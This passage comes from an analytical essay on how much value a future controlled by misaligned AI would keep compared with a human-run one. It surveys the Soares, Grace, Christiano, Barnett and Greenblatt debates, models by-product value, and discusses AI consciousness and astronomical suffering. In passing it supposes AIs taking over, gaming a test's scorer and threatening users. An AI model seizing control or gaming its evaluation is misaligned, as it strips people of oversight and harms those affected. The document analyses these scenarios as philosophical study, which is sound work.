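Soares distinguishes selfish desires, such as his liking for vanilla ice cream, from broad ones, such as wanting everyone to have an ice cream they enjoy and wanting aliens to satisfy their alien desires. He doesn't mind if AIs prefer chocolate, but he wants them to have the broad desires. Those are human values too, and a mind can lack them just as it can lack a taste for vanilla. A person can think fondly of an alien ant-queen and hope that she gets what she wants, but this gives her no reason to think fondly of people.

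This is a good answer to anyone who would be content with whatever an AI wants. An AI that fills space with squiggles adds no new culture to the universe, and it would destroy any strange and wonderful civilisation in its way. Someone who objects to that outcome is already judging futures by some standard, and has to ask whether the future an AI creates would meet it.

But the title's claim is too weak to show that v is near 0. As one commenter on the essay pointed out, broad concern for others might not arise automatically but still be fairly easy to instill. Another suggested that humans became cosmopolitan because they evolved among other agents they benefited from helping, and that training AIs to cooperate in groups might have a similar effect. Soares says he is stating his position and won't spend much time arguing for it. He shows that an AI might lack cosmopolitan values, but how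 likely that is depends on how training shapes its goals.

### How close is close enough

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the risks and likely course of AI, challenged several parts of the fragility argument in a 2023 talk. In one common version of the argument, there are so many possible goals that an AI is very unlikely to end up with a good one. Grace replied that there are also an enormous number of ways to arrange metal, yet people still manage to make cars. The chance of getting a good goal therefore depends on whether there is a method for finding one.

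Grace also thinks that leaving out boredom is the wrong kind of mistake to worry about. Somebody writing a list of human values might forget an item, as a person describing a face might forget to mention the nose. But modern systems learn from examples, and image generators trained this way include the nose and produce much better faces than Grace could draw. An AI might similarly learn her values more accurately than she could describe them.

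Her other objection is that a future may not have to match a person's values exactly to be good. A person's values are not very coherent, so Grace pictures them as a small cloud of possibilities instead of a point, and humanity's as many overlapping clouds. She thinks she would plausibly be quite happy with a long-run future that some other human had chosen, even if it differed somewhat from her own ideal. If so, that is evidence against extreme fragility.

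Grace mentions a reply to the comparison with faces, which is that the generator produced a typical face. A system asked for the most face-like image possible may produce something horrifying, because it searches for whatever scores highest by its own slightly mistaken standard. An AI with a supercluster's worth of resources might do the same with human values. The comparison with other people has a similar limit. Two humans usually care about most of the same things and differ in how much weight they give them, so the comparison shows that a future can still be valuable under different weights, but not that it can be valuable if something humans care about is left out.

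The disagreement therefore depends partly on how hard the AI would optimise for its goal. Small errors in the goal could do little harm if the AI built the sort of civilisation it had learned to recognise as good. An AI that searched all possible arrangements of matter for the highest score would be much more likely to produce a future that no human would choose.

Grace also points out that many goals are short-term and give an agent no reason to take over the world. For example, she would like a green card, but even a much cleverer version of her would find easier ways to get one than seizing power. This is a reason to lower the probability of takeover, p, but it does little to raise v, because an AI that took lasting control of the future would probably have goals that made lasting control useful.

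### What AIs might inherit from human text

Yudkowsky wrote *Value is Fragile* more than a decade before companies began training their leading AI systems on vast amounts of human writing. These systems have learned a great deal about what people value, so a reader might conclude that they no longer lack the parts of human values Yudkowsky worried would be missing.

However, knowing about a value isn't the same as having it, as another commenter on Soares's essay noted. A con artist may understand kindness very well. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a better argument in his replies to Soares, which is that training also affects how AIs behave. Developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and to work in settings that reward kindness to people. If similar pressures made humans kind, Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that they wouldn't make AIs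 kind.

Christiano estimates that humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. On his reading, Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90% confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth. Yudkowsky explains human kindness by a long list of historical accidents, which he thinks AIs are very unlikely to repeat. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. If ten separate things each made humans somewhat kinder, he argues, then kindness doesn't require one rare coincidence, and other minds will probably have some causes of kindness of their own. He concedes that an AI would lose its kindness if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

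Soares replies that there are many ways to care about the preferences of the weak, and that most would not go well for humans. For instance, an AI might grant people's wishes literally and ruin all but the most careful people.

This dispute matters a great deal to people alive at the time, because a trillionth of the 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's supercluster is ten stars, far more than everyone on Earth would need. It matters very little to a total utilitarian, because good lives around ten stars would raise v by only about a trillionth. So v could be almost exactly 0 even if Christiano is completely right about kindness to existing humans. He also doesn't think his argument makes a takeover acceptable. He puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and says that handing over control would probably be a mistake even if it didn't.

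To raise v noticeably, AIs would have to devote a substantial share of the universe to things worth having, and they might not do so even if they cared substantially about those things. Suppose that an AI gives 90% of its concern to squiggles and 10% to flourishing lives, and that a given amount of energy produces one unit of either. If each extra unit always matters as much to the AI as the last, it will spend everything on squiggles, because it values a unit of them nine times as much. If extra units matter less and less, it will divide its resources. With logarithmic returns, it would spend 10% on flourishing lives, and v would be roughly 0.1. Inheriting human concerns would therefore raise v most if AIs also inherited the human tendency to want some of many things.

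They might also inherit worse traits. A commenter on Soares's essay asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness wouldn't also have a trace of the human pleasure in watching enemies suffer. Grace suggests that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users, may have picked up human goal-seeking by imitation. Soares makes a related point that the more aliens' values overlap with ours, the further the value of their futures could be from that of empty space, for better or worse. A partly human AI is more likely than a squiggle maximiser to create something wonderful, and also more likely to create something terrible.

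### What misbehaviour by current systems could show

Evidence from current systems could in principle help show what training instils, but misbehaviour is hard to interpret. When the Bing chatbot made threats, it might have been pursuing some goal or only copying the way people write.

If an AI broke the rules of a test to find out how the scoring works, it would appear to care about the process that grades it. That is close to Yudkowsky's picture of a goal left over from a training signal. But this behavior wouldn't show whether that interest would become the only thing a powerful AI wanted. If it did, and the AI filled the galaxy with whatever satisfied its scorer, the result would be about as valuable as paperclips.

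But the cheating would be very weak evidence about what the AI would do if it controlled a galaxy. During a test, finding out how the scorer works is useful for many different goals. Similarly, a student who breaks into an examiner's office wants something from the exam, but we wouldn't infer that exams are her ultimate goal. The cheating also wouldn't show what goals the AI would have after years of reflection, once nobody was scoring it, or whether its successors would share them. It would show that training can produce a system that breaks rules in pursuit of unintended aims, which is mainly relevant to the probability of takeover.

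The case for a v near 0 therefore still rests mostly on theory. The claim that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good values is its firmest part, but the inference from imperfect training to the loss of nearly everything is the most doubtful. Someone might reasonably give the argument a 70% chance of being right and expect a takeover to preserve half of the future's value if it is wrong, which would make their v 0.15. With Bostrom's figure for the value lost to each year of delay, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify a delay of about 8.5 million years instead of 10 million. If r were 0.1%, it would justify 8.5 years instead of 10.

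## Value made on purpose and value made as a by-product

An AI that wanted only squiggles would still need mines, factories and laboratories to make them, and minds of some kind would do the work. If those minds had good lives, the AI's civilisation would contain a lot of welfare. That welfare would be by-product value, meaning value that arises from activity aimed at something else. A total utilitarian could agree that misaligned AIs would share none of our goals and still put v close to 1, if by-products were valuable enough.

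*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, started a long exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. The exchange was largely about how much by-products would be worth.

### Barnett's case for indifference

Barnett argues that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer aligned AIs to misaligned ones. Utilitarianism doesn't favour human preferences over anyone else's. If AIs are moral patients (beings whose welfare or interests count in their own right), then satisfying their wishes is good too. AIs in control of the future would presumably satisfy their own wishes, whether or not humans shared them. He compares a person who wants a luxury watch with an AI that wants to make a paperclip. Neither aim is especially noble, but a mind may get satisfaction from achieving either. The argument depends on whether AIs would be conscious,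 or at least have preferences that count. Barnett thinks sophisticated AIs probably would be conscious, whether aligned or not.

One objection is that some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, so AIs that shared human preferences would sometimes pursue that aim. Barnett finds this more plausible than the claim that aligned AIs are likelier to be conscious, but still weak, because few people are total utilitarians. Apart from wanting children, most people show little desire to create new conscious beings, and when they do so on a large scale, they usually have another purpose, such as producing meat. Many human intuitions also conflict with utilitarian aims. For example, people generally want to leave natural habitats alone, even where a data centre could support immense numbers of conscious AIs.

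Misaligned AIs might not share those intuitions. They would also learn from human writing, so Barnett expects them to pick up human moral concepts and perhaps some concern for conscious experience. He thinks they could be more utilitarian than humans, since he doesn't consider humans very utilitarian.

He expects people with aligned AIs to spend their wealth mainly on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs producing these goods were conscious would then depend mostly on whether conscious workers were more efficient than unconscious ones, and he sees no reason why the answer should differ between an economy that makes watches and one that makes paperclips. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment work is "very uncertain, and plausibly approximately neutral", and so is the value of delaying AI to allow more of it. This means v might well be about 1. In the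 comments he put the chance that alignment work is harmful on this view at more than 30%, and perhaps more than 40%.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the post missed the key considerations. He argued that Barnett had misjudged where most of the value would come from, though he made clear that he was not arguing that human control would be better. Whether humans or AIs control the future, Greenblatt expects the "vast, vast majority of moral value" to come from agents who are deliberately trying to create it. He thinks that economic production would use only a tiny fraction of the available computing power, that only part of that fraction would matter morally, and that this part would have much less value per unit of computing than minds designed to have the best possible lives.

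Christiano had made a similar argument a decade earlier in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He suspected that altruists would produce most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. Self-interested people may make a pleasant world for themselves, but they have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure those people can enjoy life. A productive population might crave survival but feel no joy, and self-interest would not lead it to change.

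Barnett answered that motives make no difference to how much happiness is worth. A utilitarian should value an AI's intense happiness equally whether the AI produced it for selfish reasons or another AI produced it out of kindness. This seems right, but Greenblatt's main objection was about how many minds would exist. There are about ten billion humans, and he thinks they would be extremely inefficient at turning a galaxy's resources into welfare if they spent everything on themselves. Someone who valued good lives as an end in themselves would create vastly more minds.

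Barnett argued that the point about numbers counts against human control, because a small, very rich human population might contain less welfare than a huge population of AIs who each consumed less. Greenblatt thought the welfare in either population would be negligible compared with what deliberate effort could produce. He also doubted that AIs would want good experiences for themselves, because he expected current training methods to give them preferences about outcomes in the world.

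Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Greenblatt had read the post as claiming that most of the future's value would come from AIs labouring to supply consumers. Barnett at first accepted a summary to that effect, then withdrew his endorsement. He said the idea was plausible in some scenarios, but that he had no strong opinion about it and his argument didn't depend on it. His main point was that a utilitarian should see little difference between AI consumption and human consumption. He also used "consumption" to mean almost anything agents do to satisfy their preferences, which could include spending computing power on creating good lives. It is easy to agree that consumption in this broad sense is what matters, but that doesn't tell us whether the value comes from deliberate effort or from by-products.

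### A model with two sources of value

A simple model separates the two. Suppose a civilisation uses a share *a* of its resources on purpose for what is good, and each unit of resources used this way produces one unit of value. Everything else produces *e* units of value per unit of resources, as a by-product. The civilisation's average value per unit of resources is then a + (1 − a)e, and the retained fraction is the AI civilisation's figure divided by the human one:

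v = [a(AI) + (1 − a(AI))e] / [a(human) + (1 − a(human))e].

The table assumes that humans would devote 10% of resources to the good, and that misaligned AIs would devote 0.1%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The delays are for reducing a small risk of takeover by one percentage point.

| By-product value (e) | Retained fraction (v) | Break-even delay if r is a billionth | Break-even delay if r is 0.1% |
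|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 9.9 million years | 9.9 years |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 9.8 million years | 9.8 years |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.0 million years | 9.0 years |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 4.7 million years | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 900,000 years | 11 months |
| 1 | 1 | none | none |

Two people could therefore agree completely about what humans and AIs would want and still disagree about whether a takeover would destroy 98% of the future's value or 9%.

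By-products can matter a great deal even if they are much less valuable than what deliberate effort produces. Their value per unit, e, only has to be about as large as a(human), the share that humans would devote to the good. In this example, v reaches one half when e is about 0.09. If humans devoted only 1% to the good and AIs 0.01%, an e of 0.01 would be enough. So the less altruistic you expect humans to be, the more by-products should count in your estimate.

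Greenblatt remarked that the chance of humans and AIs both being selfish should mostly cancel out of the comparison. It does if e is close to zero, because v is then roughly a(AI) divided by a(human), and halving both shares leaves the ratio unchanged. But if by-products are worth something, say with e at 0.1, halving both shares raises v from 0.53 to 0.69.

If by-products are good but less valuable than what deliberate effort produces, and equally valuable in both civilisations, they can bring v closer to 1 but never above it. In this model, v could exceed 1 only if the AI civilisation devoted a larger share to the good than ours, or if its by-products were more valuable. Barnett's argument about population size is a reason to expect more valuable by-products. For instance, if e were 0.2 for the AIs and 0.05 for humans, v would be about 1.4, even though the AIs devoted a hundredth as much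 to the good on purpose.

By-products could also be harmful. Another reader of Barnett's post worried that fear and stress might be useful to productive minds and therefore common in an AI economy. If e were −0.05 in both civilisations, the human future would still be good overall, because deliberate effort would outweigh the harm, but the AI future would be worse than an empty universe. In that case v would be about −0.9, and the break-even delay would be nearly twice as long as when v is 0.

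### What the uncertainty is about

Suppose someone thinks e is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.5. In the example above, v would then be either 0.02 or 0.91, but averaging these two values of v repeats the mistake behind the two-envelope paradox. The right figure depends on which quantity they are unsure about.

They might know how good a deliberately created life can be, but not how good an ordinary worker's life would be. The two futures differ most proportionally when workers' lives are nearly worthless, but more total value is at stake when those lives are good, so that case gets more weight and v comes out at about 0.77. Or they might know what an ordinary worker's life is worth, but not whether deliberate design could produce twice as much value from the same resources or a thousand times as much. The case where design achieves the most then gets nearly all the weight, and v is about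 0.03.

Someone who gives Greenblatt only a 50% chance of being right about deliberate design should therefore still put v near 0.03, if they accept the 10% and 0.1% shares and trust their estimate of an ordinary worker's life. Barnett's argument is more persuasive to someone whose main doubt is whether working AIs have welfare.

### What would make by-products valuable

We can treat e as the product of three factors: the share of the remaining resources that would run minds, the share of that mental activity that would involve welfare, and how good that welfare would be compared with the best the same resources could produce. If each factor is 10%, e is 0.001. For e to be one half, three equal factors would each have to be about 80%.

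The first of these factors depends largely on what the civilisation wants. Greenblatt imagines that 90% of people compete for status by buying land on Earth or the best-looking stars, which would require very little computing. A squiggle maximiser might use many minds while building its factories, but it would eventually turn most matter into squiggles. AIs that wanted to go on doing research, trading or talking to each other would keep minds running for as long as the energy lasted.

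Whether that activity involves welfare depends on the facts about AI consciousness and on which kind of utilitarianism is right. Barnett points out that if satisfied preferences are good in themselves, they may count even in a mind that feels nothing. That would raise e, though perhaps not for a squiggle maximiser that needed only one mind to want all the squiggles.

The remaining factor compares an ordinary working life with the best life anyone could design. Greenblatt thinks optimisation is so powerful that people will mostly get particular things by trying to make them. This is convincing, because a company selecting for output has no reason to create the happiest possible worker. But it only shows that e is probably well below 1. For v to be near 0, e also has to be well below a(human), which might itself be quite small.

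Greenblatt also thinks that altruists could buy computing cheaply from people who mainly want status. If 10% of people wanted to create good lives and the rest wanted rare stars, most of the computing could go to the altruists, and a(human) would be much higher than 10%. This trade works because the two groups want different things. Altruistic AIs would find it harder to trade with squiggle maximisers, since both would want as much matter and energy as they could get.

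### Whether AIs would aim at the good

If by-products are worth little, the answer depends on how a(AI) compares with a(human). Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who joined the discussion, illustrated this with a toy model in which a million possible values are consistent with human moral concepts. Humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's own, and give each equal weight. A misaligned AI gets its own random selection from the same million. Shah's values then get a weight of one in a thousand in a human future and an average of one in a million in an AI future, so v by his values is 0.001 if e is zero.

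Barnett objected that this treats utilitarianism as a rare accident. He thinks that creating many good experiences is a fairly simple goal that many kinds of conscious mind might adopt, and he guessed that GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average human. (A chatbot's answers to moral questions are weak evidence of what its successors would do if they controlled a galaxy.) Shah replied that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and that AIs might lack some of these. AIs might not have the intuitions that stop humans from being utilitarians, but they could equally lack the ones that lead some humans to utilitarianism, and an AI with neither would not be a utilitarian.

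Shah's argument seems stronger. a(human) is above zero, since some people already have the aim, but a(AI) could be exactly zero. Barnett acknowledged "some weak reasons" to expect humans to be more utilitarian on average, but thought them too weak to base such consequential decisions on. But if r is a billionth, even an expected v slightly below 1 justifies a very long delay, so a weak reason is enough. To bring the average up to 1, Barnett would need some chance that AI futures are much better than ours, and his argument about population size is the most promising support for that.

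They also turned out to be picturing different AIs. Barnett used "unaligned" to mean AIs that ordinary training has made docile and easy to work with, but that still differ from humans in the way employees differ from their employers. Such AIs might well run a decent civilisation, but they are not typical of the AIs that would seize control, which are the ones that matter for v. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* makes a related argument, that today's AIs are kinder and more ethical than most people. But it accepts that the comparison looks much worse for AIs once we assume that a takeover has happened. A takeover would itself be evidence that the AI's training had failed in some important way.

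Greenblatt, Barnett's main opponent, eventually guessed that a future run by other humans would be worth 5 to 20 times less, by his own values, than one run according to those values, and that a future run by misaligned AIs would be worth 20 to 100 times less. By "his own values" he meant what he would endorse after long reflection, which he expects to be only roughly utilitarian. Comparing the low ends of the two ranges gives a v of 0.25, and comparing the high ends gives 0.2. He therefore did not think that a takeover would leave almost nothing compared with human control. With v at 0.2, the justified delay is about four fifths of what it would be if a takeover left nothing.

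### Competition and reflection

These shares could change over millions of years. Christiano argues that natural selection favours patience. People who care about the distant future have a reason to save, gather resources and pass on their values, so their influence should grow relative to that of people who mainly care about themselves. If he is right, a(human) could become much higher than it is today.

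*Should we expect the future to be good?* tests this argument with a model in which a group's share of the population grows when the group spreads faster than average. If altruists who care about the long term start at 1% and spread 50% faster than everyone else, they reach 10% after about five steps and 60% after ten. But fanatics care about the future too. If the model also includes a group of fanatics that starts at 0.2% and spreads 20% faster than the altruists, the altruists rise to just over 20% and then decline. The growth rates are made up, and according to the essay, no group is likely to keep such an advantage indefinitely. The model is still useful for showing that patience helps anyone with long-term ambitions, including terrible ones.

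Among AIs too, selection for patience would raise a(AI) only if some of them cared about good lives to begin with, because a squiggle maximiser can be as patient as any altruist. If a single AI had secure control and copied its goals exactly into its successors, there would be no selection, and a(AI) might stay where it was when the AI took over.

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith raised the broader worry that good values may have an inherent disadvantage in competition. Civilisations that spend energy on good lives have less left for growth, so those that care only about expanding might crowd them out. This could happen in the human future too. If competition drove both shares to zero, v would rise to 1 for any positive e, because both futures would contain only by-products. Delaying AI to prevent takeover would then be pointless, but only because humans would also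 have lost nearly everything that deliberate effort could have added.

Reflection might instead widen the gap. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge as they become wiser and more intelligent, but expects less agreement with AIs because training may leave them with strange and specific values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds that people must be motivated to promote what is good, as well as converge on the right view. With e at 0.1, v would fall from 0.53 to 0.18 if reflection raised a(human) from 10% to 50% and left a(AI) at 0.1%.

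Barnett has little faith in reflection. He notes that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, and that each generation hands the world to people whose values it cannot choose. He thinks anyone who worries about AIs' values should worry almost as much about ordinary value drift. Shah does worry about value drift, but less than about AIs' values, because he shares much more background with future humans than with AIs. The history of utilitarianism can support either side, since it shows both that values change a great deal and that humans came up with utilitarianism without help from AI.

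One reader suggested that even someone neutral about alignment should want humans to stay in charge, to keep the option of handing over later. Barnett replied that delay isn't neutral, since waiting means the next generation of humans replaces us instead. Greenblatt added that the option is valuable only if the people in charge would eventually use it well. He also drew a different lesson from Barnett's premises. If neither humans nor misaligned AIs would do much good on purpose, he argued, both futures would waste most of the value they could have had. He thought humanity should in that case consider willingly giving most resources to a carefully designed AI with moral views that people broadly accept. Designing such an AI would presumably take time, so someone who agreed with Barnett that v is about 1 could still have a good reason to delay.

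## Whether the AIs would have welfare, and whether it would be good

For a total utilitarian, by-products add value only if somebody benefits from them. The AIs in control might have welfare, and they might also create other minds that have it, such as workers, research assistants or simulated people. Any being with welfare could have a good or bad life. The AIs in control could differ from the minds they create, both in whether they have welfare and in how good their lives are. For example, an AI that feels nothing could run a galaxy of miserable workers.

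In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no one in it who is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children". Even if such a society settled the whole supercluster, v would be 0.

### What makes a mind conscious

A mind is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if it feels like something to be that mind. Functionalists believe that this depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of, so a computer that did the same processing as a brain would have the same experiences. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively agree. They think that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that some AIs designed quite unlike a brain could be too.

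On a biological view, whether a system is conscious also depends on what it is made of. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to have a mind. Bostrom and Shulman reject his position, but if Searle is right, an AI civilisation running on ordinary computers would be Bostrom's empty Disneyland, with no conscious beings in it, however clever it was.

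Barnett expects sophisticated AIs to be conscious, and his best evidence comes from octopuses. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he notes that the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, and that octopus and human brains have almost no corresponding structures. If both are conscious, as many people believe, then consciousness arose at least twice and is probably not a rare accident. He adds that most scientific theories explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that AIs could share.

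Shah replied that this shows only that consciousness tends to arise in minds that evolved. An animal has to learn with the same brain it uses to act, and pleasure and pain may be evolution's way of making that work. But when developers train current AIs, a separate procedure compares the system's output with a target and adjusts the system from outside, so the system never receives the score as an input it could feel. Shah put the chance that something like this is right at perhaps 20%, which he called a very made-up number.

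The octopus is evidence against Soares's view that human consciousness is an accident of our history. It is weaker evidence for Barnett's conclusion, because octopuses and humans both had to learn while they acted.

Conscious AIs might also stop being conscious. The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted in Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, observes that human consciousness is associated with new tasks that need slow, careful attention, while an experienced driver can handle a familiar road with little conscious attention. A superintelligence that had mastered everything might not need consciousness. Competition could also eliminate it. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", in which people upload their minds to computers and evolution eventually eliminates the kinds of beings we care about. Because that scenario starts with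 humans, it lowers the expected value of a human future too.

Assessments of today's systems leave most of this open. Bostrom and Shulman say it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that developers risk mistreating AIs that merit moral consideration, which they extend to any system if the evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. This low bar is sensible for deciding how to treat an AI, but it doesn't help much with v, which depends on how high that probability is.

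Even a confident conclusion about whether current chatbots have welfare would not apply to AIs in control of a galaxy. Those AIs would probably have redesigned themselves many times by then, and they would have kept consciousness only if it was useful to them, they valued it, or intelligence requires it.

### Preferences without consciousness

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* notes that rational capacities would matter most on a broadly Kantian view, so the AIs in the empty Disneyland might still deserve moral consideration if they could reason, even though they felt nothing. People would then have duties towards them, but this wouldn't by itself add welfare to Bostrom's sum.

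A utilitarian who cares about satisfied preferences could count the AIs' satisfied preferences as adding value. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that we can attribute preferences to a machine without settling whether it is conscious, because a preference can simply be part of a convenient explanation of its behavior. On the preference view, an AI that wanted squiggles and got them would be well off.

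It is harder to say how well off the AIs would be. Some versions of the view exclude unreasonable preferences, and the usual example is a person obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Wanting to fill the universe with squiggles looks like the same kind of preference. Versions that do count it need a way to compare its strength with that of other minds' preferences. Behaviour alone can't provide one, because a mind that wanted everything a thousand times as much would make the same choices. If the view gives every mind equal weight, an AI that rules a galaxy might count for no more than a digital thermostat.

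Preferences can also be very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once. If such wishes count fully, the best use of the supercluster is to fill it with such minds, but an AI whose goal is to make squiggles has no reason to do that. So a preference utilitarian has less reason to expect v to be exactly 0, but still needs an argument to put it near 1.

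### A 70% chance of being conscious

In his exchange with Shah, Barnett considers the objection that a total utilitarian should clearly prefer human control because misaligned AIs might not be conscious. If they are only 70% likely to be conscious, humans certainly are, and a conscious AI civilisation would be exactly as good as a human one, then v is 0.7.

Barnett answers that conscious AIs might be better than humans from a utilitarian point of view. They might be more intensely conscious, get more welfare from each unit of energy or matter, or care more about creating happy lives. A small chance that the AI future is much better than the human one can outweigh a larger chance that it is worth nothing. For instance, if there is a 30% chance that the AI future is worth nothing, a 65% chance that it matches the human one and a 5% chance that it is ten times as good, v is 1.15. He compares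 AIs with genetically engineered humans and with Neanderthals brought back from extinction. A small chance that these beings lacked consciousness wouldn't show that a world with them was worse, because they might also be better than us by utilitarian standards.

Shah agreed that there is a positive reason to expect AIs to have more value per unit of matter, but he didn't think this made them any more likely to aim at utilitarian goals.

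The example also has a flaw that neither of them raised in that exchange. It compares AIs with humans, but v compares two futures, and most people in a human-controlled future might be digital too. Bostrom's estimates imply that space could hold vastly more simulated minds than biological people. So it matters whether the 30% doubt is about digital minds in general or only about the AIs.

Doubt about whether any computer can be conscious hardly affects v. If computers can't be conscious, the AI future is worthless, but the human future also loses nearly all its value, because only its biological population would have welfare. That possibility therefore adds almost nothing to the expected value of either future, and v stays very close to 1.

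If the doubt is whether these particular AIs have the right design, v is 0.7, because humans could fill space with minds of a different design. People who cared about this would have a strong reason to find out which designs are conscious before they settled a galaxy, while an AI that cared only about squiggles would not. Human control therefore has an advantage even for someone who is quite sure that machines can be conscious, although the size of that advantage depends on whether people would do the research and act on it.

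### How many minds, and how well they could live

Many of the minds in an AI civilisation might be workers. Tomasik thinks even a paperclip maximiser would keep a few intelligent robots to supervise its finished factories, and would devote at least a few planets' worth of computing to science, strategy and planning for hostile aliens. That is a tiny share of a galaxy, but it could support an enormous population by present standards.

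The controlling AI might make up a large population by itself. Bostrom and Shulman believe that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If they are right, an AI that installed a copy of itself at every star in Bostrom's supercluster would have ten trillion times the welfare of a single copy, whether that welfare was positive or negative.

These minds could in principle live far better than we do. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they describe nine ways for digital minds to become one. Some of these involve needing fewer resources. A digital mind doesn't need food, housing or transport, and it can't catch a disease. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of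 life.

AIs could also have better experiences than people do. Human pleasure and pain evolved because they helped people reproduce, so boredom and tolerance soon wear down most pleasures. Our worst pains may also have evolved to be stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal or sexual encounter affects those chances nearly as much per second. Engineers could ignore these constraints and build minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst torments.

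Shulman and Bostrom also think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most welfare for the resources they use. If welfare grows faster than resource use as minds get bigger, a few giant minds would be best, and if it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny ones would be. Some of their other routes to higher welfare add less to the total, which is what a total utilitarian cares about, than they might seem to. Running a mind a thousand times faster gives it a thousand times as much life per year, but it also takes hardware that could have run other minds.

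Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a wide range of popular theories of well-being, digital minds could produce vastly more welfare than biological humans from the same resources. So v could be above 1, but only if AIs would create more of these minds than humans would. Suppose, for illustration, that digital minds produced 120 times as much welfare from the same resources, and that AIs filled the supercluster with happy ones. If humans would have kept all of it for biological people, v would be 120. If humans would have given half of it to equally happy digital minds, v would be just under 2. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest, which would still make humans astronomically rich. Compared with that future, the AI civilisation in this example would have a v of only about 1.0001.

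There are also reasons to doubt that misaligned AIs would create super-beneficiaries. Digital minds would not necessarily be happy, and cheap copying could make workers' lives worse. Shulman and Bostrom expect competition to push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, and owners to delete minds frequently to make room for more productive versions. Someone who thinks early death is bad in itself, beyond the loss of the years that would have followed, will count these deletions as a further harm.

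### How v could fall below zero

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk as one that would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has existed on Earth so far. Such an outcome wouldn't necessarily make v negative. For a total utilitarian, v is negative only if the suffering outweighs the happiness of everyone who will ever live. If one life in a thousand across a galaxy were hellish, the suffering would far exceed all the suffering in human history, but the happiness in the other lives might still outweigh it.

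People who give suffering more weight will judge more futures to be worse than nothing. Sotala and Gloor describe the view that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, and someone who holds it may think the human future is worse than nothing too. The retained fraction is then misleading. If the human future is worth −100 and the AI future −200, dividing the second by the first gives a v of 2, although the AI future is worse. Anyone with this view should compare the two values directly.

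The most obvious victims of a misaligned AI would be the robots that work for it. Pain evolved as a way to guide behaviour, so it may be the simplest way. An AI could therefore build robots that suffer simply because such robots work well. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a machine could get the benefits of pain without suffering. Tomasik suggests that an AI might switch off its robots' fear and physical pain so that they don't hesitate in danger, but still leave them in anguish when they fail at their tasks.

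A misaligned AI might also create workers without positive emotions. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory on which negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build up an individual's skills and social ties. An AI that wanted obedient workers might find the negative emotions useful and the positive ones unnecessary. This is speculative, because nobody knows whether the theory applies to minds so different from ours. Still, suffering could be common even if the AI had no wish to cause it, and an AI without empathy would have no reason to look for a design that caused less suffering.

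An AI could also do great harm out of scientific curiosity. It might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to study their psychology, and then delete them. It might rerun the evolution of life, with all the animal suffering that involved, to learn where to expect aliens.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls suffering of this sort "incidental", because it is a side effect of other aims, and uses "agential" for harm that someone intends. Conflict between AIs could lead to agential harm if one AI created minds and mistreated them, or threatened to, to extort something from another. This works only if the other side cares about suffering. A squiggle maximiser would give up nothing to prevent torture, so two of them would have no reason to threaten each other with it. The danger is greater if some powerful AIs,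 humans or aliens are compassionate and others are ruthless. If a single AI took over, it might have only aliens left to threaten.

Sotala and Gloor report an argument from Carl Shulman for expecting more happiness than suffering overall. Civilisations might devote some of their resources to producing as much pleasure or as much suffering as possible per unit of energy. If the two are equally easy to produce, these efforts could outweigh everything else, so even a slight tendency towards kindness would make the total positive. This is fairly reassuring about a future with many different groups, since more people want to create bliss than torment. It is much less so about a takeover, because a single AI with no compassion could ensure that nobody optimised anything for happiness. Whether v was positive or negative would then depend on the side effects.

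### Whether human control would mean less suffering

Tomasik has tried to compare the suffering that would result from an uncontrolled AI with that from an AI inspired by human values. He gives scores in arbitrary units, with suffering as a negative number, and says he made them up.

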